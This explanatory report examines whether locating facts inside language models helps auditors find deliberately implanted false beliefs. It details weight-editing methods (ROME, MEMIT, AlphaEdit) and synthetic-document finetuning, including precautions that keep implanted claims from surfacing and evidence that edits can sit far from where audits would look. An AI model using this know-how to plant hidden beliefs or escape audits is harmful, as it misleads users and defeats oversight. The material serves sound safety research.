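# Does locating a belief inside a language model help auditors find implanted beliefs?

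## How beliefs are implanted in a language model and what an auditor can inspect

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns facts by training on a very large body of text, so it continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". An implanted belief is a claim, usually false, that someone deliberately made a model treat as true after its ordinary training. The two main ways to implant one are to rewrite a small part of the model's numerical weights directly and to train the model further on invented documents written as if the claim were true.

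Safety researchers do much of this work. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) proposed using false beliefs to overwrite a model's knowledge of dangerous topics, to build misbehaving models for study, and to set traps that would reveal a misaligned model. An attacker could use the same techniques. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warned that someone could plant misinformation or bias with weight edits that take little compute. An auditor, meaning a person or AI agent who investigates a model for hidden or unwanted properties, may therefore not know the model's history. Researchers disagree about whether knowing where a piece of knowledge is stored in the model would help the auditor.

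### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Information added by one layer therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

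A layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens: it copies something from the stream of an earlier token into the stream of a later one. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, and also known as a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. If $h_l$ stands for the residual stream at a given token after layer $l$, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

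The last two terms are what the layer's attention and its MLP block add to the stream. To compute its contribution, the MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the outcome by another matrix. That last matrix, $W$ from here on, is the one that the best-known editing methods rewrite. The vector that goes into it is a key, $k$, and the vector that comes out, $Wk$, is a value.

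An auditor examines a model's weights and activations in different ways. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models that appear in much of this research, have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights respectively. Activations are the vectors the model computes while producing an answer, so they change with every prompt. An implanted belief that outlasts a single conversation must be stored in the weights, but the auditor has to run the model on some text to see how the belief affects the activations.

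### Facts as triples, and what "believe" means here

Most work on editing treats a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the subject is the Autonomous University of Madrid, the relation is "is located in", and the object is Spain. To inject an error, an editor keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with Sweden. Researchers then check that the edited model outputs Sweden for the original sentence and for rewordings of it, and that it still places other Spanish institutions in Spain.

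It is less clear what it means for a model to believe that the university is in Sweden. Wang and colleagues used "believe" loosely, for behaviour that agrees with a claim across a wide range of contexts, and conceded that LLMs may not have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, likewise mean only that the model "behaves as if it does". In their experiments, which supply the false fact in the prompt, they also score a response as a failure if the model credits the prompt as its source, because a model that has absorbed a fact should state it as its own knowledge.

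Philosophers have objected to the word "belief" on several grounds. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare question-answering system has no beliefs in the strict sense, because it only generates likely continuations of text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a model's internal representations may not count as beliefs if they do not steer its behaviour stably from one prompt to another. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a representation to count as a belief. It should be accurate, coherent (the model should not rate a claim and its negation as both likely), uniform across subject areas, and used, meaning that it affects the model's output.

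Implanted beliefs can be unstable in practice. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the inverse square law. By the behavioural definition, the model believed the inverse cube law in some contexts, and "belief" can mean little more than that in this field. That is enough for an auditor, because a model that gives users false answers is a problem whether or not its inner state counts as a belief.

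### Rewriting one matrix: ROME

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) set the pattern for direct editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used causal tracing to find the parts of the model that matter for recalling a fact. Causal tracing corrupts the input and restores one internal state at a time. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They then treated the matrix $W$ in one such block as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. Here the key represents the subject, and the value carries what the model has to recall about it.

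Editing the memory takes three steps.

1. Choose the key $k_*$. The editor runs the model on short texts that end with "Autonomous University of Madrid" and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. Since that vector varies with the preceding words, the editor averages it over many texts with different random openings, some two to ten tokens long.

2. Choose the value $v_*$. Here the editor searches by gradient descent for an output vector that, when substituted for the MLP block's normal output at that token, makes the model answer "Sweden". A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model continues a phrase like "Autonomous University of Madrid is a", so that the place remains a university. No weight has changed yet.

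3. Insert the pair. The editor replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the existing entries as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ is the edited one. The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and $C = KK^T$ describes which directions those keys tend to occupy. The editor estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. $\Lambda$ is a column vector proportional to the gap between the value the editor wants and the value $W$ returns. The superscript $T$ denotes the transpose, which turns columns into rows.

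Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ confirms that it does its job, because the denominator of $\Lambda$ cancels and what remains is $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. The effect on any other key $k$ is just as easy to work out:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is a single number that equals 1 for the university's own key and is close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it once $C$ has discounted the directions that all keys share. The edit therefore barely changes the output for unrelated subjects. It is called "rank-one" because, whatever the prompt, it can change this matrix's output only along one fixed line, the line from the old value to the new. The hope of finding edits in the weights rests largely on this simple structure, which holds even though the matrix has millions of entries.

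When Meng and colleagues first tested ROME by editing single facts in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the intended answer for 99.8% of edits on a standard question-answering set.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME does much worse when an editor applies it thousands of times in a row. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it that way to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022), only 21.0% of the edits succeeded. Their replacement, MEMIT, reached 96.7%.

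MEMIT differs in two respects. It inserts a whole batch of facts in one calculation, and it divides the work among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact the editor first finds the vector that the residual stream ought to hold after layer 8 in order to produce the new answer. The difference between that vector and the present one is the amount to make up. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The editor works upward and recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change low in the stack alters what every higher layer receives. Within one layer the change to the matrix is

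$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and $R$ holds the gaps between the outputs the editor wants from this layer and its current outputs. Like $C$ in ROME, $C_0$ summarises the keys of existing knowledge, but here the summary is multiplied by a weight that the editor sets. A larger weight protects old facts more but stores the new ones less accurately. For the university in Madrid, MEMIT would make a small change toward Sweden in each of six matrices, whereas ROME makes one large change in a single matrix.

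The trade-off between old and new knowledge is what AlphaEdit tries to remove. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, observed that the keys of ordinary knowledge leave some directions in the space of possible keys almost unused. A change that responds only to those directions cannot affect the old facts, however large it is. To find the directions, they collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix $K_0$, decompose $K_0K_0^T$ into its principal directions, and keep those along which the keys have next to no extent. From these they build a projection matrix $P$ with the property that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for any change $\Delta$. It follows that

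$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the matrix returns the same values as before for every key in the sample. The mathematical name for such a set of directions is the null space. The full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the solution stable. MEMIT's formula has a penalty for disturbing old keys inside the inverse; here the penalty is gone, and $P$ does the protecting.

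The protection is good but incomplete. The cut-off for "next to no extent" is a small positive number (0.01), and a sample of 100,000 facts doesn't cover everything a model has learned. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Fang and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.9% for AlphaEdit, against 65.7% for MEMIT. But the AlphaEdit model's score on closely related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same figures. With further editing, they found that performance held up to about 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000, with uneven results on newer families of models. An attacker who wants to plant one lie needs far fewer edits, so an auditor cannot count on the kind of collateral damage that would make a heavily edited model look broken.

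### Training on invented documents

A triple is too narrow a format for most claims worth implanting. Someone who believed that cakes are baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, would also have related beliefs about recipes, ovens and kitchen safety, and replacing a single object wouldn't cover them all. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had to split each story into single-sentence edits before testing AlphaEdit on claims like this one.

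Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts from the story. The procedure below is the one Wang and colleagues set out, as adapted by Slocum and colleagues.

The researchers begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake example, it would present 450°F as the standard temperature and give reasons and background; the version that Wang and colleagues used also recommended frozen butter. The researchers extract a list of key facts from this description. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as a textbook chapter or a news article. The model develops specific ideas for each kind and writes several documents for each idea. It then critiques and revises the drafts to make them more realistic and consistent. Wang and colleagues at first thought this revision greatly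 increased belief, but they later found a bug that had made the unrevised drafts unusually poor. After they fixed it, revision still helped, but more modestly.

Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. An auditor may therefore be able to spot a carelessly implanted belief because the model mentions it unprompted, but the precautions that reduce this are published and easy to apply.

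Finally, the model trains on the mixture by predicting each next token, as it did with web text. Nothing in the data instructs it to tell users about 450°F. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to save resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to each of the chosen matrices. The resulting chat model uses the false temperature in tasks quite unlike the documents. Asked to write software for a smart oven, it may put 450°F in the code, and the same figure can affect its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF often produced this kind of spread, except with claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, while AlphaEdit largely failed to do so.

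SDF remains in regular use. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 generated documents on a world in which people had come to regard reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective) as helpful to AI safety, again mixed with an equal share of standard pretraining text. In a newer variant, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each document preceded by its own fact in a tagged slot in the prompt. The model learned to act on whatever the slot contained. After training on ten thousand facts, it answered 86% of simple questions about unseen facts in line with the planted claim and without mentioning the prompt as the source, compared with 9% for the original model. The weights of such a model hold a general tendency to adopt claims, while the particular false belief comes from the prompt, so an auditor who searched the weights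 for a specific falsehood would find none.

### Three places that are easy to confuse

Talk of "where a belief is" can refer to any of three places, and much of the dispute turns on keeping them apart.

- The **storage site** is where the model carries information about a fact when it recalls it. Causal tracing is meant to find this.
- A **control site** is any place where a change to the model will alter what it says about the fact. There can be many.
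- The **edit site** is the place where someone actually changed the weights.

Suppose that causal tracing shows the information "Spain" building up in layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J when the model completes a sentence about the university. Those layers are the storage site. An editor running ROME with its default settings would change layer 6 instead. If the model then answers "Sweden", layer 6 was already a control site and is now the edit site too. An auditor who used localization to identify the components responsible for this knowledge would correctly find where the old fact was stored, but would look for the edit in the wrong layers. With SDF, the edit site includes every matrix that received a correction in training, and nobody selected those matrices for their knowledge about baking.

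Hase and colleagues distinguished storage from control with model editors in mind. They concluded that causal tracing shows where a representation carries factual information, and that where best to intervene is a different question. An auditor also needs to know where a past edit changed the model. Finding the storage site helps with that only if it leads to the altered weights, or if an implanted claim looks different in storage from one the model learned in the ordinary way.

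### What the auditor can inspect

How much any of this matters depends on what the auditor has in hand. There are three levels of access.

- **Outputs only.** The auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, as any customer of a commercial model can. The difficulty is choosing what to ask. Nobody who leaves out Spanish universities will hear about Sweden.

- **Weights and activations.** This is the position of someone who has downloaded a model. Besides questioning it, the auditor can look for statistical oddities in the matrices, run causal tracing, or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as "the model treats this statement as true" off the activations. Youssef and colleagues worked with a strict version in which the auditor has the edited matrix but neither the original matrix nor any hint of the edited fact. If $W' = W + W_N$, where $W_N$ is the edit, the auditor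 knows the sum and has to infer one of the terms.

- **Weights and activations, plus the original model.** Now the auditor can subtract. For a ROME edit the difference between the two sets of weights is zero everywhere except in one matrix, and there it is exactly the rank-one term of the formula above. For a model that has undergone SDF the difference extends over many matrices and is harder to read, but the auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. The models examined this way in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) include one that researchers trained on false tips for baking cakes.

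A company checking its own model for tampering will normally have the original to compare it with. Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin may have no original, or may have only the uploader's claim about which model it was based on.

Views on how an auditor should use this access fall roughly into three groups. The first, which draws on the results of Hase and colleagues, is that localization is a poor guide to tampering, because the place where a model appears to store a fact is weak evidence of where someone could have changed it. The opposing view, which the work of Youssef and colleagues supports, is that an edit leaves marks in the weights or activations that an auditor can trace, even without the original model or the prompt behind the edit. The third is that auditors do better by questioning the model than by looking inside it.

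## The case that localization is a poor guide

The case against localization rests on editing experiments, mostly from two papers. Hase and colleagues measured how well the location of a fact predicts the success of an edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is good evidence for the location of a behaviour. Both found a very weak connection. Neither paper is about audits, so applying their findings to auditing requires a separate argument.

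### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the vectors that the model computes along the way.

2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. Most of the information about the subject is now gone, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

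3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the subject again but overwrites the vector at one chosen token and layer with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector must have carried information that leads to it. The tracing effect is the size of the recovery:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

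Here $o$ is the correct answer, $r$ the relation, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the corrupted subject, and $v_{(t,\ell)}$ the clean vector at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. To compare facts, Hase and colleagues divided this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which for the Space Needle is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the effect would be 0.47 − 0.001 = 0.469, or about 51% of the gap.

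Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, and the high values mark the storage site. A single MLP block contributes too little to show up clearly, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues used five in their main experiments.

Meng and colleagues had earlier traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks were responsible for most of the recovery at that token. But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If they were right, a trace shows where a fact is stored, but an editor could put its replacement in another of those layers.

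### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

An average over 1,000 facts can hide large differences between them. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, many traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere between layers 4 and 9, yet they still work well. Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether an edit works better when the trace for that fact peaks in the layer being edited.

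Their facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. They took about a tenth of it and kept the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each one had a location to find. For every fact they used ROME to insert the false alternative at nine different layers, one at a time: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

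$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that makes the model certain of the falsehood scores 1.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, meaning that edits there worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there. The negative sign probably matters little, since the correlation was −0.006 with Meng and colleagues' original metrics, and at most other layers it was near zero. But if tracing were a useful guide, the correlation should be clearly positive. Hase and colleagues also repeated the test with traces taken only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit, and found no positive correlation at any layer.

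Across all the edits pooled together, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit can succeed in a layer that does not hold the fact because it overrides the information stored elsewhere. A strong enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten other layers, whether they come before or after it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also saw a difficulty with this hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream.

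Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *KnowledgeDebugger*, which presents a software tool for trying out edits. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 and the default setting was layer 17, but edits at the two layers had similar results.

### Five versions of the editing task

Inserting a falsehood may simply be the wrong test, because it doesn't obviously require finding the truth first. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely in one respect or another. With the Autonomous University of Madrid as the subject, the full set is:

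- **Error injection:** make the model answer "Sweden". This is the original task.
- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give whatever answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** lower the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact amplification:** raise the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact forcing:** add noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and make the model answer "Spain" regardless.

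They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with ordinary finetuning of one layer or five, under a limit on how much any weight could change. Across these twenty combinations of task and method, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance that the choice of layer explained. For erasure it added at most 0.3 points, which is perhaps the most surprising result, since one would expect the storage site to matter when the aim is to remove what it holds.

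Tracing was partly successful only for fact forcing. It raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6% when Hase and colleagues finetuned five layers, and by 2.7 points when they finetuned one. They attributed the gain to the noisy input, since tasks with a clean input showed no comparable gain, whatever the target answer. Fact forcing has little practical use, though, because it makes a model answer correctly about a scrambled name, which nobody needs. Even for this task, choosing one good layer for all facts would work better than using each fact's trace.

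Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, a wider tracing window, and a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero and measures the damage. They also considered whether every layer might hold a little of every fact, in which case an edit to any layer would reach part of the fact. To test this, they selected the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME edits to those facts, tracing added 0.2 points.

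### Was there anything for tracing to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at eight of the nine layers, and only the last, layer 28, did badly. A critic can fairly say that this left very little variation in edit success for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% must also come from the contrast between layer 28 and the rest, which makes that figure less impressive.

Looking at outcomes that vary more addresses this problem. Hase and colleagues also scored edits on reworded prompts and on similar subjects that an edit should leave alone, and the other editing methods they tested succeeded less uniformly than ROME. The table gives the percentage of variance explained in each case when the task was to insert a false fact into GPT-J.

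| Outcome and method | Layer only | Tracing only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Original prompt, MEMIT | 67.7 | 2.4 | 67.8 |
| Original prompt, finetuning one layer | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Reworded prompts, ROME | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Reworded prompts, MEMIT | 24.6 | 0.0 | 26.9 |
| Similar subjects unchanged, ROME | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The row for ROME on reworded prompts is the best test. The choice of layer leaves about 72% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that, compared with 0.1 in the headline result. The effect is statistically significant, but it would give almost no help to someone choosing where to edit. Some of the remaining variance is probably unpredictable noise. The critic is right that the headline figure overstates the case, but the weak connection isn't an artefact of ROME's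 high success rate.

A more serious limit is the narrow range of models and facts tested. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were already old in 2023, and both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple relations. Hase and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently.

### What a successful edit reveals about location

Researchers often try to confirm a localization by editing the candidate site. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, they take that as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch tested how strong that evidence is, using truthfulness rather than single facts.

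They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in all. An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method then pushes each selected head's output in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. The score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

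Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, applying the same kind of push to each set. The selected heads did far better, and pushing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair. The probe and the push both come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poorly aimed push. A better edit to the same random heads might have worked.

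To find out, they searched for the best possible edit at any given set of heads. They trained a small change to the model that made truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones, and allowed it to write only at the chosen heads:

$$r^{l+1} = r^{l+1}_{\text{orig}} + \langle a^l, o^l\rangle \sum_{h} W^l_h\, b^l_h$$

In this formula, $r^{l+1}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $r^{l+1}_{\text{orig}}$ is what it would have been without the edit, and $o^l$ is the combined output of the layer's heads. Training finds the vectors $a^l$ and $b^l_h$. The edit adds $b^l_h$ at head $h$, and this vector is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The matrix $W^l_h$ maps this addition into the residual stream, and the scalar product $\langle a^l, o^l\rangle$ sets its strength.

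Applying this edit to the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful as training without any restriction on heads. Applying it to 16 random heads was often just as effective, even though the simpler push had failed at those same random heads. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like very good evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch repeated the search with one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the result of unrestricted training, but none of those five had an accurate probe.

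A successful edit is evidence for a location only if it would be less likely to succeed elsewhere. When random sets of 16 heads often do as well as the selected set, success is weak evidence for the selected set. Success at a single head is more informative, because the edit succeeded at only about a fifth of the 24 random heads. But if those heads were typical, it would succeed at more than 200 of the model's 1,024 heads, and success could not show which of them was the single location of truthfulness.

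The experiment is limited to one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness is much broader than a single fact about a university. The edits were also less local than "a single head" suggests. Each edit writes at one head, but its strength depends on $o^l$, the output of all 32 heads in the layer, so other heads may supply some of the information that makes it work.

The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch thought that probing might locate something about what the model "knows" rather than what it writes. They did not think this would help with monitoring, because "changes in completely unrelated locations can change the behavior". To monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, auditors would have to show that only those heads control it, or at least that the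 behaviour requires them, and a successful edit does not show either.

### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the pessimists but narrows their claim. Some of it casts doubt on the trace itself. Benz and colleagues traced the same facts in GPT-2 XL with different wordings. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appeared at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few cases, chosen to demonstrate their tool, and the model is old. If the problem is common, though, an auditor would have trouble finding even the storage site, because the layer identified would depend on how the auditor worded the prompt.

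*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that layers can matter. These models fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Park and Jo edited two such models, four consecutive layers at a time, and compared the success of each edit position with the average tracing effect in those layers. In LLaDA (8 billion parameters), the rank correlation was 0.98, so tracing ranked the layers in almost the same order as editing success. In Dream (7 billion parameters), the correlation was only 0.33.

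Faulty tracing does not seem to explain the low figure for Dream. Park and Jo also located facts with gradients and by knocking out MLP blocks, and both methods agreed closely with causal tracing. The difference was that edits in Dream kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already declined. Park and Jo compared averages for whole layers, using separate sets of facts for tracing and editing, so their results don't contradict the finding that tracing fails to predict whether editing an individual fact will succeed. They do show that tracing can be a good guide to the best layers to edit on average in one model and a poor guide in another. Park and Jo chose their own layers by trying out edits.

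*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a similar gap for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs and leaving the weights alone. The paper studies mathematical solutions that go wrong because the model writes a single plus or minus sign incorrectly. In all five models tested, which had 14 to 72 billion parameters, most of these errors took shape in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream to see whether the sign would flip. In Llama 3.3 70B, this corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in new integration problems. In Phi-4 it changed almost nothing, although Phi-4 had the largest share of determinant errors that formed late (97%). Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, so removing one contribution leaves the others in place.

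In this study, however, the direction could be used for control in four of the five models, while random directions and interventions at control layers had no effect, so location mattered for this intervention. Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests some caution, because their selected heads also looked special until they searched for the best edit at random heads, and Agarwal and colleagues used a fixed kind of intervention. Still, the results in those four models are evidence against the claim that localization never helps with control.

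*Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well localization predicts whether steering will shift a model's answer, using 3,000 records from question-answering datasets. It scored the forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a subset of 500 records in Qwen3-1.7B, forecasts based on basic information about the record and the method scored 0.663, and adding localization features raised this to 0.678. Adding the model's response to a very weak trial of the steering raised it further, to 0.798. In two other small models, the weak trial also improved the forecasts much more than localization did.

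The layer that scores highest on a localization test can be the wrong one to change. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves, the layer where removing a component had the largest effect was never the layer chosen for the repair. In one model, the signal was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the best repair was in layers 10 and 12.

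Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that finding and modifying particular weights is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that it does not hold. But if editing the supposed storage site doesn't help, either where the knowledge is stored doesn't matter or the localization method found the wrong site.

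In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then ran three existing unlearning methods and checked whether the changes fell on the weights that held the information. They scored this on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance.

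On the task of removing email addresses from the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515 for localization. Boglioni and colleagues gave another method the storage location, and it scored 0.915, but the first method suppressed the addresses nearly as well. So an edit can control a model's output about something while almost entirely missing the weights that store it, and this time the true storage site was known.

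In the same experiment, the models leaked some of the supposedly removed addresses after further training on other personal data, and the method with the true location leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it did no better than the best ordinary method. Location therefore affected whether some of the knowledge was really gone, though it made little difference to the model's immediate answers. Randomly scattered weights are an artificial arrangement, and probably harder to find than a fact that ordinary training has placed in a few neighbouring layers.

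### From editing to auditing

None of these experiments involved searching a model for tampering. The pessimist must therefore infer that an auditor cannot know where to look, roughly as follows.

1. The location that causal tracing gives for an individual fact says almost nothing about where an edit to that fact will work. Hase and colleagues measured this in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.
2. Edits work in many places, including places with no apparent connection to the behaviour. Hase and colleagues measured this for facts, and Wang and Veitch for truthfulness.
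3. Someone who implants a belief can therefore change weights far from the storage site. This follows from the measurements, and ROME's default settings already do it for many facts.
4. The storage site is the only lead an auditor has to the edit site. **This premise is an inference, and neither paper tested it.**
5. An auditor therefore cannot know where to look.

The measurements alone support a weaker conclusion. An auditor who finds nothing wrong at the storage site cannot clear the model, because the change may be somewhere else. This is a serious problem for any plan to check only a few important components, but it does not mean the auditor has no idea where to look.

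The untested premise is open to doubt. Hase and colleagues traced the true fact in an unedited model, but an auditor would be tracing the edited model's current answer. If an auditor corrupted the university's name and restored the MLP output that ROME chose to produce "Sweden", the model might well answer "Sweden" again, and the trace would then point to the edited layer. This is only a prediction from the way ROME works. It could fail because ROME chose that output with the name intact, and a trace corrupts the name. Experiments on unedited models can't show whether the prediction is right.

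Auditors may also not need to know where to look. GPT-J has 28 matrices of the kind that ROME edits, one in each layer, so an auditor can inspect them all but needs a way to recognise an altered one. Youssef and colleagues found that the rank-one change can reveal the edited layer, and this clue would not depend on where the model held the original fact.

Beliefs implanted by training are likely to be harder to find this way, since training can spread the changes over the whole network. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's components to check whether their own procedure had left a recognisable mark on the weights that held the invented people's details. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.485, against 0.438 for random guessing.

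## The case that localization can still help an auditor

Someone who accepts every measurement from the editing experiments can still make two arguments that localization helps an auditor. The first is that Hase and colleagues tested only one kind of localization, which looks for the parts of a model with the largest effect on its answer, and that another kind works better. The second is that an auditor wants to know whether somebody has already edited the model, and where, rather than to find a good place to edit.

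### Looking a fact up and putting it into words

The main evidence for the first reply comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which builds on earlier research that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a model completes "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", the earliest layers combine the tokens of the name. MLP blocks in the next few layers look up what the model has learned about this person and add it to the residual stream, so the vector at the end of his name encodes "basketball". Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract the sport, move it to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

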